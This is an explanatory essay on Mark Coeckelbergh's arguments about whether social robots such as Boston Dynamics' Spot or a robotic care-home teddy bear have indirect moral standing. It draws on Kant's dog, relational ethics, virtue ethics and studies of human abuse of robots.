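# Mark Coeckelbergh on virtue, indirect duties and the moral standing of social robots

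## Moral standing, Kant's dog and Coeckelbergh's earlier relational view

Mark Coeckelbergh is a professor of philosophy at the University of Vienna who has written books on robot ethics, AI ethics and the philosophy of technology. Social robots are built to interact with us much as a person or a pet would. In two 2021 papers, Coeckelbergh argues that people can have moral reasons to treat these robots well even if the robots feel nothing.

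In a well-known case from February 2015, the robotics company Boston Dynamics, then owned by Google, released a video of Spot, a four-legged robot weighing 160 pounds. To show how hard Spot is to knock over, smiling employees kick it in the side, and it staggers and recovers. Many viewers disliked the video. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quoted a Reddit user who knew that the robot was not sentient but would still have "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". The animal rights group PETA told CNNMoney that it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate. At one moment Spot seems to cower, an impression that The Independent's *Robot dog* attributed to projection and to the mechanisms that keep the robot upright.

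The roboticist Noel Sharkey told CNN that kicking the robot dog Spot would be unethical only if Spot could feel pain. But he added, as Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) also reports, that many philosophers have thought animals were clockwork and still held that we must be kind to them. Coeckelbergh has spent more than a decade on the question these remarks raise, which is whether it can be wrong to mistreat something that cannot feel pain.

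An entity has moral standing (here the same as moral status) if it counts morally, so that one can treat it rightly or wrongly. A moral patient is a being to whom someone can owe something, while a moral agent is a being whom others can hold responsible. An infant is a patient but not yet an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* likewise distinguishes beings who can recognise moral claims from beings who can suffer moral wrongs.

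Moral standing is direct when it rests on the entity's own properties, such as a capacity to suffer, and indirect when it rests on something about the humans who relate to the entity. Coeckelbergh takes these terms from Immanuel Kant, who applied them to duties. Svoboda defines both kinds of duty in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*. A person has a direct duty to an entity if and only if she morally owes something to that entity itself. She has an indirect duty regarding an entity if and only if she has a direct duty to someone, possibly herself, and that duty requires something pertaining to the entity. For example, if she has promised a neighbour to water his plants, she has a direct duty to the neighbour and an indirect duty regarding the plants.

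Applying the word "indirect" to moral standing rather than to duties is a bit of a stretch. The encyclopedia defines a morally considerable being as one that others can wrong, and nobody can wrong the neighbour's plants. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) accordingly called indirect moral standing a "weak" form of moral standing.

### The properties approach

Sharkey's first remark is an instance of what Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach, which derives an entity's standing from what the entity is like in itself. The reasoning has three steps:

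1. Any entity with property P has moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

If P is consciousness and S is moral rights, the inference implies that every conscious being has moral rights. But it doesn't show that any entity lacks them. Excluding robots requires the stronger premise that nothing *without* P has S, which Sharkey adds with the word "only". Many philosophers accept such a premise. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, lists David Chalmers among those who take consciousness to be necessary for moral status.

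In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013; in print 2014) is sceptical about both premises. He asks how we know that P is the property that matters, and how we know that E has P. On the first question, the animal ethicist Peter Singer holds that the property is the capacity to suffer, while Tom Regan holds that it is being the "subject of a life", roughly a creature with wants, memories and a welfare of its own. Nobody has a "Book of Values" in which to look up who is right, and people who felt sure of the answer in the past gave no standing to slaves or animals. On the second question, we cannot observe another being's consciousness directly, and biologists keep discovering new facts about fish and even plants.

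These doubts are serious in the case of a fish but weaker in the case of Spot, since hardly anyone suspected it of feeling the kicks, and Coeckelbergh himself does not see how robots could have direct standing. They also assume a very high standard for knowledge. The philosopher Steve Torrance objected that posing the problem this way is itself Cartesian, because it demands absolute certainty, as Descartes did. Coeckelbergh conceded the point, writing that he had beaten the standard approach at its own game but that one could not stop there.

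Coeckelbergh has another objection, which would hold even if both questions were settled. Elderly people stroke and cuddle Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, and talk to it as they would to a baby. Usually they know that it is a machine. On the properties approach, one can only say that they are making a mistake, and he thinks that calling them childish or ignorant explains neither what they do nor what they experience.

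### The man who has his dog shot

Sharkey's caution about being kind to clockwork animals has a famous precedent in Kant. Kant held that we have duties only to rational beings, which for him excluded animals. He still criticized a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him.

The example comes from the *Lectures on Ethics*, which consist of students' notes that Kant never authorised (Camenzind 2021, *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*). The blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) quotes the passage at length. It begins by likening a dog's long and faithful service to merit. The master must therefore reward the dog and look after it until it dies, because in doing so he cultivates his duty to humanity. A man who has the dog shot breaches no duty to the dog, which is "incapable of judgment", but he "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which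 he ought to exercise towards people.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published himself, he instead emphasizes a human being's duty *to himself*. He writes that cruelty to animals is opposed to this duty because it dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering and "gradually uproots a natural predisposition that is very serviceable to morality". Even gratitude to an old horse or dog, considered as a direct duty, is "always only a duty of the human being to himself".

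There are at least three arguments in these few lines, and a good deal depends on which of them a writer about robots borrows.

The most familiar version rests on a prediction. Flattery sets it out as follows: if we regularly treat animals badly, we become more likely to treat humans badly; we ought to avoid what makes us more likely to treat humans badly; so we ought to avoid treating animals badly. In *Brutalisation Argument*, the German bioethics centre DRZE gives the argument that name and illustrates it with William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751), in which a boy, Tom Nero, starts by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer.

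The prediction might well be true of animals. Svoboda mentions a substantial body of research that suggests some connection between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people. He objects that even a true prediction would not create a duty. Kant himself describes a benefactor who is cold by temperament and helps others purely because he ought to. So a man could shoot his dog, grow colder, and still do everything he owes to other people, though he would find it harder. The prediction is therefore only a basis for advice, which he is free to ignore.

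The argument avoids this problem when read as a claim about a duty to oneself. Svoboda reconstructs it from a direct duty to work at one's own moral perfection. Someone with that duty may not do things that erode her virtues, and needless cruelty erodes them, whether or not any human being suffers for it later. Camenzind also finds a duty to oneself in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and concludes that the usual objection to Kant's "fragile empirical claims" applies only to the *Lectures*, where the duty is to others.

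Dividing the two texts this way seems a little too neat. The *Lectures* also contain the remark that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves", and the *Metaphysics of Morals* still contains a psychological claim, that cruelty dulls a feeling. Kant now locates the damage in the man's sensibility rather than in his later conduct. This makes it harder to measure, but someone could still ask whether it happens.

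The remaining argument, from the *Lectures*, is that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. Shooting the dog is evidence of what the man is already like, even if it causes nothing further. This is why a smile matters in the Boston Dynamics video, though it could make no difference to a robot without feelings. The video is poor evidence against the engineers because they were testing whether a machine could keep its balance. Kicking Spot every evening to hear it clatter would be stronger evidence of a man's character.

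A standard objection applies to all three arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Kant that someone who sets a cat on fire does not simply disrespect humanity but also wrongs the cat, which an indirect view misses. This objection seems to me strong enough that few people today would be satisfied with Kant's account of dogs and cats. It is much weaker for robots. If Spot feels nothing, the argument misses no separate wrong to Spot, so Kant's reasoning may fit robots better than dogs.

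Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, explicitly extended Kant's argument about animals to robots. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) explored whether our tendency to project emotions onto robotic companions could lead to limited legal protection for them, modelled on animal abuse laws. She draws on the Kantian argument that we become inhumane persons if we treat animals inhumanely, and says, in a sentence Coeckelbergh quotes, that this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions".

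The extension is less automatic than "logically" suggests. According to Flattery, Kant expected cruelty to animals to lead to cruelty to people because animals resemble us in being sentient. Spot resembles a dog in its shape and movement. Experiments would have to test whether that resemblance is enough for cruelty to Spot to lead to cruelty to people, since findings about real dogs do not settle this. Coeckelbergh expected the evidence on robots to be as disputed as the evidence on violent video games, so he preferred to say that habitual abuse is bad for the abuser's character, whether or not anyone else suffers.

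### Standing that grows within relations

Coeckelbergh was once less sympathetic to this kind of argument. In a 2010 paper, he asked whether we should give moral consideration to intelligent robots, and he began with the direct arguments. Rights theories and utilitarian theories both set criteria, such as consciousness or sentience, that robots do not meet. At first, virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses or forms, seemed to him to avoid this problem. If abusing a robot is wrong because the abuser fails to exercise compassion, nobody has to show that the robot is conscious.

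He then argued that virtue ethics does not escape the reliance on properties. It calls for compassion but does not specify towards which entities, or what compassion towards them consists in. A virtue ethicist who wants to include Spot and exclude a toaster needs a criterion, and the likely candidates are again properties. The virtues also need a justification. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, holds that a virtue is a trait human beings need, given their nature, in order to flourish, which is a claim about what kind of thing a human is. In Coeckelbergh's view, direct and indirect arguments therefore both rest on ontological features, meaning facts about what an entity is. Direct arguments rely on features of the robot, and indirect ones on features of the human who deals with it.

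He also had a more intuitive worry that if the point of compassion is my own good character, I might need to exercise it on only one pet or one robot. This is not very convincing, because a person who is kind to her own dog and cruel to everyone else's is not compassionate. But behind it is a better objection. He thought moral concern should not have its source *solely* in the person who gives it, and that something about the receiver should matter too. This objection also applies to his own later arguments for indirect standing.

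Coeckelbergh instead proposed a relational approach, which he developed alongside the philosopher David Gunkel (the two were still replying to its critics in 2025). In the 2010 version, people give moral consideration to entities within social relations. An entity's features still count, but as they appear to the people who live with it, in a particular setting. On this view, it makes no sense to ask about the rights of robots in general. Similarly, Coeckelbergh says that before asking what sort of animal a pig is, we should look at how people relate to pigs in industrial meat production and compare that with how they relate to their pets.

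Coeckelbergh went further in the paper printed in 2014. He worried that "relations" would become one more abstraction, a new set of facts from which philosophers read off an entity's status, so he turned to the person who ascribes that status. Her language, surroundings and culture already shape how she sees a robot when she meets it. She can call it a "machine" and "it", or a "companion" and "he". The nursing home where she lives may encourage her attachment to Paro or discourage it. She also belongs to a culture that already divides the world into people and things. On this view, moral standing "grows within the moral relation; it is not prior to it".

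The part about language has some experimental support. Darling asked people to strike Hexbugs, small toy robots that look nothing like humans. Coeckelbergh reports that people hesitated significantly more to strike the same toy when it came with a personal name or a backstory.

The relational approach is also meant to answer the sceptic. Coeckelbergh argues that we need not worry about how to gain knowledge of the robot, because we already stand in a relation to it and know it through that relation. A woman who has lived with Paro for a year does know a great deal about living with it, but she does not know from this whether it can suffer, which is what the sceptic was asking. Coeckelbergh would say that she no longer needs to ask, and that we should instead discuss her relation to the robot and whether it is a good one.

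In 2010 Coeckelbergh allowed that people might have some obligations towards robots, but added that no one could say what these were apart from particular relations and contexts. By 2021 he acknowledged that the relational approach helps explain how someone comes to treat a teddy bear or a robot as a kind of person, but that treating it this way does not seem to justify giving it moral standing. The approach also leaves open whether we owe robots anything. In the case of Spot, it helps explain why viewers felt sorry for the robot, but not whether the engineers ought to stop kicking it. His four conditions for indirect standing are an attempt to close this gap.

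## Four arguments for giving robots indirect moral standing

In the first of his 2021 papers, Coeckelbergh asks whether we should treat "Teddy Bear 2.0", his name for an intelligent robotic toy, as a "Kantian dog". He means an entity that we believe has no direct moral standing, or whose direct standing we know nothing about, but that we may still have reason to treat well. He proposes four conditions under which we should give a robot indirect moral standing. Each condition is sufficient but not necessary, since there may be other reasons for giving a robot standing.

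He chose the conditions because of an intuition that humans matter morally, regardless of who or what else does. He thinks our reasoning about robots should do justice to the ways we relate to them as "social, feeling, playing, and doubting beings", and each adjective corresponds to one of the conditions.

Suppose a robotic bear comforts Ruth, who lives in a care home, and her visiting son wants to smash it. He bought the bear and still owns it, so the easiest reason for leaving it alone, that it belongs to someone else, does not apply. Coeckelbergh also sets ownership aside, because it protects any kind of object. Flattery points out that property law forbids a man to smash his neighbour's car windows but not his own, whereas a law based on Kant's argument would also apply to owners, as laws against animal abuse do.

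### What smashing the bear would show

The character argument adapts Kant's reasoning about the dog:

1. The son has reason not to do what would show or form a bad character, as he and others see it.
2. Smashing the bear would show or form a bad character.
3. So he has reason not to smash the bear.

This argument rests on the son being a moral agent who lives among other people and cares how they judge him. Coeckelbergh adds other people's judgment to Kant's argument. In his wording, a robot meets the condition if other humans would see someone who mistreated it as a bad person, or as likely to do bad things to humans.

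The phrase "show or form" combines two of the arguments in Kant's remarks about the dog. Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, call the robot versions of these the "moral character argument" and the "moral cultivation argument". Only the cultivation argument depends on a prediction about what the son will be like next year.

Taken literally, Coeckelbergh's condition depends on what onlookers happen to think. If everyone in the care home found robot-smashing funny, the bear would not meet it. If they despised anyone who didn't greet the bear, failing to greet it would count as mistreatment. Coeckelbergh's answer is that people's shared moral experience limits what they can come to agree on. It would be simpler to treat the onlookers as witnesses, whose judgement is good evidence of the son's character but can be wrong. If he is smashing the bear because its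 battery has caught fire, a resident who sees only the hammer is mistaken about him. But then his motives are what matter, and the condition no longer needs to mention the onlookers.

Onlookers can also be too compassionate. Miyahara and Shimizu argue that this is true of a person who listens sincerely to a chatbot's request for better treatment just because an employee making the same request would deserve to be heard. She lacks what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. A wise onlooker might therefore think no worse of the son for switching the bear off while a recorded voice pleads with him. This doesn't excuse smashing the bear with a hammer, since he can decline to treat it as a person without destroying it.

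The character argument does not justify a law either. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, argues that distaste is not enough to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Many people dislike visible tattoos, but that is not a reason to ban them, and we would not pass a law against decapitating teddies. But Coeckelbergh is looking for a moral reason, and Sweeney leaves room for those. She says that teaching a child to destroy its teddies in "a series of sacrificial ceremonies" would be legal but not good parenting.

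### Attachment and joint activity

The attachment argument starts from Ruth instead of her son:

1. Ruth has direct moral standing, so others ought to respect her feelings.
2. She is attached to the bear and would suffer if her son smashed it.
3. So he has reason not to smash it.

Here the relevant human capacity is to feel and care, which makes Ruth a moral patient. The relationship can be entirely one-sided. Coeckelbergh gives a very similar example, in which he might decide not to hit a care robot because he respects the feelings of the patient it comforts. The patient can also ask others, on the same grounds, not to mistreat the robot.

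Sweeney doubts that such feelings carry much moral weight. On her view, fictional dualism, a social robot is a mechanical object for which we create a fictional character in our minds. We may leave a cinema in tears and be laughing about it minutes later, and we don't make life decisions out of empathy for someone in a film. Her doubts seem right about people who watched the video of Spot, but less so about Ruth, who holds the bear every day. Flattery mentions soldiers who wanted their own damaged robots repaired rather than replaced. Even if Ruth is grieving for something partly fictional, the attachment argument depends only on her grief being real.

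Coeckelbergh's argument from play and collaboration appeals to consequences:

1. It is wrong, other things being equal, to spoil a good activity that someone enjoys or needs.
2. Ruth does her daily exercises with the bear and would give them up without it.
3. So her son has reason not to smash it.

This argument concerns the human capacity to play and work together. Coeckelbergh compares the robot to a dog that a child plays with and to a blind person's guide dog. He requires the joint activity to be ethically good, so a robot that helps a burglar would not qualify. He adds no such requirement to the attachment argument, although people also grow attached to things that are bad for them.

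A more serious problem is that Ruth's son would also have reason not to smash the clock she inherited from her mother, or the wheelchair that takes her to breakfast. Few people would say that a clock or a wheelchair has moral standing. Coeckelbergh accepts part of this. He says that the arguments also apply to ordinary teddy bears, but that he tailored them to machines that interact with people and appear to be alive. One could reply that Ruth exercises with the bear, which responds to her, while she uses the wheelchair to get to breakfast. She does experience them differently, and Coeckelbergh thinks that human experience is what counts. But the difference is irrelevant to an argument from consequences, because losing the wheelchair would probably be worse for her.

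These two arguments give the son good reasons to put down the hammer, but the same reasons apply to anything people love or need. Whether we call this "moral standing" is largely a matter of words. The protection also ends when the relationship does. If Ruth dies and nobody else cares about the bear, the only remaining reason not to smash it concerns her son's character, unless someone suspects that the bear is more than a thing.

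### Giving the bear the benefit of the doubt

Coeckelbergh calls his remaining argument precautionary:

1. If someone seriously doubts whether an entity has moral standing, and wrongly denying it standing would be much worse than wrongly granting it, then we should grant it some.
2. After a year with the bear, Ruth seriously doubts whether it is a mere thing.
3. So we should grant the bear some standing, at least enough to rule out smashing it.

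This argument rests on our capacity to doubt. Coeckelbergh again points to people's past mistakes about other humans and about animals. He imagines a dog owner in Kant's time who generally shares the belief that dogs have no direct standing, but who sometimes wonders about his own dog. It would have been better for him to err on the side of caution. Similarly, if we cannot tell whether we are dealing with a human or a program online, we had better not press a button that would destroy it.

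Coeckelbergh asks for "serious doubt" when he lists his conditions, but he writes "any doubt" when he explains this one, and by that standard nearly everything would qualify. He suggests that the doubt of the person who interacts with the robot is enough for some standing, that others may challenge it, and that widespread agreement would justify a more robust standing. Ruth's doubt would therefore restrain her son even if he had none, though he could try to argue her out of it. Coeckelbergh might take the son's side, since he sees no case for direct robot standing himself and puts the burden of proof on anyone who does, although he remains agnostic for the purposes of the paper.

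He classes the precautionary argument as indirect because it starts from a human's doubt, not from the robot's properties, but this is hard to accept. Ruth is unsure whether the bear has standing *of its own*, and if she is wrong to deny it, she wrongs the bear. If everyone were certain that the bear felt nothing, the precautionary argument would have no force, while the attachment argument would still work.

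Coeckelbergh's later work supports the same conclusion. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) gives as an example of the properties approach the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who argues for the moral status of AI from the capacity for sentience, or even just a high probability of it. Sebo's argument requires an estimate of how likely sentience is, while Coeckelbergh's requires only a user who doubts. But if the doubt has to be reasonable, we must again examine the bear's properties, and if it doesn't, a manufacturer can give its product moral standing by making it whimper convincingly. Coeckelbergh's argument may well be sound, but it concerns *possible* direct standing.

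### How much standing, and whether to build the bear

An ordinary teddy bear can meet these conditions too. A child may love it, and we might worry about someone who enjoyed burning it in front of her. But she is playing, and she knows that it isn't an animal. Teddy Bear 2.0 moves and responds, which helps create the illusion that something is there. It is therefore likely to attract more attachment, tempt people to more cruelty, make a better partner and raise more doubts. The bear's technical properties matter because they bring about the conditions, but in Coeckelbergh's view they do not justify its standing.

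Indirect standing comes in degrees, since people can feel more or less attachment to a robot and more or less doubt about it. A robot that we hardly relate to and have few doubts about gets very little. Coeckelbergh expects indirect standing to be generally lower than direct standing, so in a fire we should rescue Ruth before the bear. He gives no scale, and offers his conditions as "working criteria" for discussion and experiment. He also distrusts the question of how much standing something deserves, because asking it means stepping back from the entity to judge it from above. But a care home can't avoid that question if it has to choose between repairing the bear and paying a carer for another afternoon.

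In 2023, Flattery argued that defenders of the Kantian argument, among whom he counts Coeckelbergh, have a reason to resist producing lifelike robots. If abusing these robots makes people treat humans worse, we could build them and protect them with rights, or we could build as few as possible. Kant had no such choice about dogs, because people did not make them. Flattery prefers building as few robots as possible by default, because it reduces the risk to humans more effectively and avoids a new and contentious change in the law.

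He calls the resulting principle "Minimize Sentient Appearance", which says that, all else being equal, designers should make robots seem as little like sentient beings as possible. A transparent panel showing the circuits would not be enough, because people react to apparent pain even when they know they are looking at a machine. The principle allows robot vacuum cleaners, even though some owners treat them as pets, because Flattery is concerned with involuntary reactions to apparent sentience, not with how people choose to regard an object.

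Ruth's bear may be an exception, because Flattery allows other moral reasons to outweigh the principle, with healthcare as an example, and the bear's lifelike behaviour is presumably what comforts her. His reasoning applies most directly to the claim that abusing robots forms bad character. It also extends to the precautionary argument, because if being wrong about the bear is risky, so is manufacturing things we might be wrong about. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Flattery discusses, similarly argues that designers should avoid making robots to which their owners could have moral obligations.

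### The octopus

Coeckelbergh thinks the same conditions can help animals, such as an octopus, when we are unsure what they feel. We would not trust someone who tortured an octopus to sit in the same room as our child. We might be attached to the octopus as to a pet, play games with it, or need it for an experiment. We might also doubt whether it can feel pain. Any one of these would give it some indirect standing, on top of whatever direct standing it has. As a pragmatist, he wants to know whether such arguments would protect animals better in practice than appeals to animal rights, which often fail.

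Needing an animal as a partner protects it only precariously, since a scientist who needs an octopus alive may later need it dead. The conditions also favour animals that people actually meet. To deal with this, Coeckelbergh borrows moral imagination from Steven Fesmire's work on the American pragmatist John Dewey. We ask whether we could *imagine* being attached to an octopus on the ocean floor, rather than whether anyone is. Moral concern can then extend to distant places, future times and potentially the whole universe.

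The argument from imagined relationships can also apply to pebbles. Flattery notes that many people kept rocks as pets in the 1970s, so it is not hard to imagine being attached to one. Deciding which imagined relationships count requires some further judgement, and for the octopus the obvious consideration is whether it can suffer.

### Humans as the starting point

Coeckelbergh finally applies the conditions to human beings. He believes we should always treat people well because they are human, but he asks what could protect them where others have stopped believing this. A woman in an authoritarian state at war, for example, might have learned from propaganda that the members of some group are not really human. She then meets one of them, feels that she owes him something, and begins to doubt what she has learned. An argument from his direct standing will not persuade her, because she has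 learned to deny it, but she can give him the benefit of the doubt.

The precautionary argument is strongest in this case. The conditions for the other arguments are least likely to hold where propaganda has succeeded. If her neighbours admire cruelty towards the group, they won't think her a bad person for it, and a regime that keeps the groups apart also prevents friendship and shared work. But if she never doubts, the precautionary argument gives her no reason to hold back either. Coeckelbergh offers his arguments as a second line of defence, and acknowledges that they are "hypothetical", not "categorical", and so apply only where their conditions hold.

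He also points out that the arguments presuppose the direct standing of humans, which is a difficulty for the whole project. Ruth's grief gives her son a reason only because Ruth herself matters. Coeckelbergh says it is inconsistent to question the standing of robots and octopuses so readily but never question our own. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, makes a related complaint about relational views in general, arguing that giving robots standing because of how humans relate to them puts humans back at the centre. This is a fair description of the four conditions, and it makes them hard to reconcile with the later claim by Gunkel and Coeckelbergh that humans "need not be the moral reference point".

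Coeckelbergh has two replies. The first is that indirect standing is an addition to direct standing, so nobody has to give up the direct standing of humans to use his arguments. This reply is safe, but it leaves the special position of humans unchanged. The second, more ambitious reply is that the arguments don't require human standing to be absolute, only a working view of humans as social, feeling and doubting beings, which we draw from experience and can revise. He thinks this reply is worth developing, and admits that it may "collapse the very distinction between direct and indirect moral standing", because a thoroughly relational view would always consider both parties to a relation. It would also create a problem for the attachment argument. If Ruth matters because of how other people relate to her, we need to know why those people matter.

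The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas seems to offer a way out. For Levinas, the face of another person interrupts me and calls for a response before I have asked what kind of being this is. He meant this to apply only to humans, but Coeckelbergh and Gunkel extended it to animals in a 2014 paper. Coeckelbergh suspects that Levinas still relies on direct standing, with otherness as the property that confers it. He therefore takes only part of the view: moral concern can be *directed towards* the other even though its *basis* is the experience of the person who responds. If the bear turns its head and Ruth's son lowers the hammer, he may be thinking about the bear and not about his own character. This only partly meets Coeckelbergh's 2010 objection that the source of moral concern should not lie solely in the person who gives it, because the concern is now directed towards the other but its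 source is still that person.

Basing human standing on relations creates another problem. According to *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article in *AI and Society*, social AI challenges the view that human moral status derives from the interactions through which people come to respect and value one another. We often make mistakes in how we relate morally to others, and developers make these mistakes more likely when they design machines to evoke moral responses. We then need some further basis for telling in which relations we ascribe status properly. Without one, Ruth's bear, which answers her warmly every morning, might have a better claim to moral standing than the silent resident in the next room whom nobody visits.

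## Virtue and vice towards robots as practice, habit and performance

In his second 2021 paper, Coeckelbergh discusses only the argument from character, that smashing Ruth's bear is wrong because it is vicious. He argues that philosophers who use this argument have looked for the vice too narrowly.

One of them is Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, imagines a man beating a lifelike robot dog, which flinches and cries out, until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. Like Coeckelbergh, Sparrow avoids relying on a prediction that the man will go on to beat real dogs, because the evidence on such effects is so disputed. He thinks the beating is enough, because only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot. Philosophers call this kind of account agent-based, since it judges an act by the motives and character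 behind it. (Sparrow doesn't think that kindness to robots is likewise a virtue, but Coeckelbergh sets that claim aside in this paper.)

In her book *Technology and the Virtues*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks which character traits people must cultivate to live well with new technologies, and calls these traits "technomoral virtues". Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* quotes her as writing that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots "are not living well". This claim is about the torturers' own lives, so it does not depend on whether they later hurt anyone.

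Some people outside philosophy reason in a similar way. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because of the possible effects on other people and on the rude person. One participant said bystanders would think that "the person is not a nice person in general". In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robots being physically abused. Participants who scored low on a measure of progressivism tended to judge the abuser's character, while high scorers reasoned more about the future.

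Coeckelbergh argues that Sparrow and Vallor leave three gaps in their accounts. First, they say too little about how a person's virtue depends on the people around her, although Vallor does describe human identity as formed through relationships. Second, they pay too little attention to time. If people acquire virtue gradually, we should ask how someone came to abuse a robot, as well as what the abuse reveals now. Third, neither makes the body central to virtue, even though kicking a robot is a learned movement.

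One of Sparrow's own examples shows why social context matters. He imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at and beats the black one. Many people would call this racist. But the robots might differ only in the colour of their casing, and nobody could recognise the beating as racist without knowing something about how people have treated one another. The man's attitude is therefore racist partly because of facts outside him.

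### From the person to the practice

Virtue ethics focuses on the user rather than the robot. Coeckelbergh shifts the focus to the practice in which the user learned to act as she does. He takes the concept of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

In MacIntyre's *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, a practice is a complex, socially established, cooperative activity with its own goods and standards of excellence. Football and farming are practices, but throwing a football with skill and planting turnips are not. The goods of a practice are "internal" if people can get them only by taking part in that kind of activity.

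MacIntyre gives the example of a child who plays chess because he gives her candy for it. As long as she wants only the candy, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Once she values the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess requires, she defeats only herself if she cheats. A virtue, in MacIntyre's first definition, is an acquired quality that enables us to achieve internal goods such as these. Honesty, justice and courage are virtues because without them we could not learn from better players or accept what they tell us about our mistakes.

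Coeckelbergh concludes that virtue is never just an individual matter. We learn it with other people, and from earlier generations who shaped the practice. Vice can also grow in a practice, so we should ask what is wrong with the practice as well as with the person. He therefore considers the history behind the abuse as well as the act itself.

Coeckelbergh applies this to a sex robot called Samantha, which visitors to an electronics festival vandalised. Its engineer called them "barbarians", as if they came from outside civilised society. Coeckelbergh instead connects the abuse of sex robots with practices inside that society, such as prostitution, and marriage where marital rape is tolerated. On this view, something may be wrong with how men treat women as well as with the men who broke the robot. This is plausible in general, but he offers no evidence about these visitors, and drunkenness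 alone might explain what they did.

### How vice gets into the body

Coeckelbergh's last revision is to treat virtue and vice as bodily habits. Vallor had already discussed moral habituation, starting from Aristotle's term *hexis*. On her account, people form habits by repeating actions for reasons, and these habits then shape how they think and feel.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gives habit a more social and bodily meaning. His term *habitus* refers to the social order that a person has absorbed as lasting dispositions. Someone who grows up in a social class, for example, acquires its tastes and its ways of standing and moving, mostly without aiming to or following a rule. Bourdieu compares the result to an orchestra that plays together without a conductor.

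Coeckelbergh prefers to compare moral practice to a dance, because this draws attention to the moving body. Society "choreographs" us, and what we do is a "performance", though not a pretence. A nurse's care for a patient, for example, lies partly in her wish that he get well and partly in how she lifts and turns him, which she learned from other nurses.

To explain who choreographs these performances, Coeckelbergh draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that power works through many small, often invisible relations and trains our bodies as well as our minds. A man who kicks a robot exercises power over it, but other people have shaped how he does so, usually without giving him orders.

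Coeckelbergh also sees a link to the Confucian term *ren*, which translators often render as "benevolence" or "goodness". Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont instead understand *ren* as a process of growing relationships, and include in it "one's posture and comportment, gestures and bodily communication". On this reading, a person becomes good through how she deals with others, rather than first possessing goodness and then expressing it. Coeckelbergh thinks of virtue in a similar way, though he leaves the comparison for others to develop.

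The body seems to affect how people judge abuse. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), participants assessed behaviour towards a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet. 61% saw mistreatment when the aggression was only spoken, and 85% did when it was also physical. This fits Coeckelbergh's emphasis on movement. But hitting a device can also break it, so some participants may have been thinking about the damage.

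### The boy in the shopping mall

Researchers have documented "serious abusive behaviours" by children towards a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Suppose one of the children, an eight-year-old named Ken, kicks the robot while his friends laugh.

On an account like Sparrow's, how we judge Ken depends on his motives. If he only wants to find out whether the robot will fall over, he is curious and perhaps careless. If he enjoys the thought of hurting it, he is being cruel and is at fault, as far as an eight-year-old can be. His parents should try to change what he enjoys, perhaps by asking him how he would feel in the robot's place.

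Coeckelbergh would also ask where Ken learned to kick things that can't fight back. Ken may have a history of violence towards animals and other children, and may have learned it at home, at school or at his football club. He is still at fault, but so are the adults who let this go on, so they must change their own conduct as well as Ken's. Lecturing him will not be enough. His coach might have to stop making jokes about weak players, and Ken might have to practise being gentle, for example by helping to guide the robot through the crowd.

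There is some evidence that a child's history affects how they treat robots. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites a study by Chernyak and Gary in which children with a pet dog at home treated robot dogs better than other children did. They may have carried over a habit of handling dogs gently, but families who keep dogs could also differ from other families in ways unrelated to habit.

The setting seems to matter for adults too. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports a field experiment in which either a person or a small humanoid robot, Nao, offered people cookies. The experimenters recorded no abuse of the person, but 21 people stole cookies from the robot. Another nine touched it uninvited, and eight of these repeatedly pressed its power button. When the robot objected, two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to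 stop them.

Individual character alone seems unlikely to explain the thefts, since nobody stole from the person. The thieves may have learned that ordinary manners don't apply when a machine is in charge of the cookies. A simpler explanation is that they did not expect a robot to stop them. Both explanations involve more than individual character, but only the first supports Coeckelbergh's claim about habits.

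His account is less helpful about what to do first. Engineers have designed a tortoise-like robot to restrain children from abusing it. Putting one in the mall would change Ken's surroundings and would be much easier than reforming his football club. But if he keeps kicking smaller boys at the club, the change will have protected the robot without doing much for his character.

### Whether cruelty can belong to a practice

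MacIntyre's concept of a practice does not fit Ken's kick very well. MacIntyre defines practices by the excellence that people pursue in them, and kicking a robot, like planting turnips, is not a practice in this sense. Coeckelbergh uses the word more loosely, for almost any social setting in which people learn how to behave. Prostitution and marital violence are practices in this looser sense, but it is hard to say what their internal goods would be.

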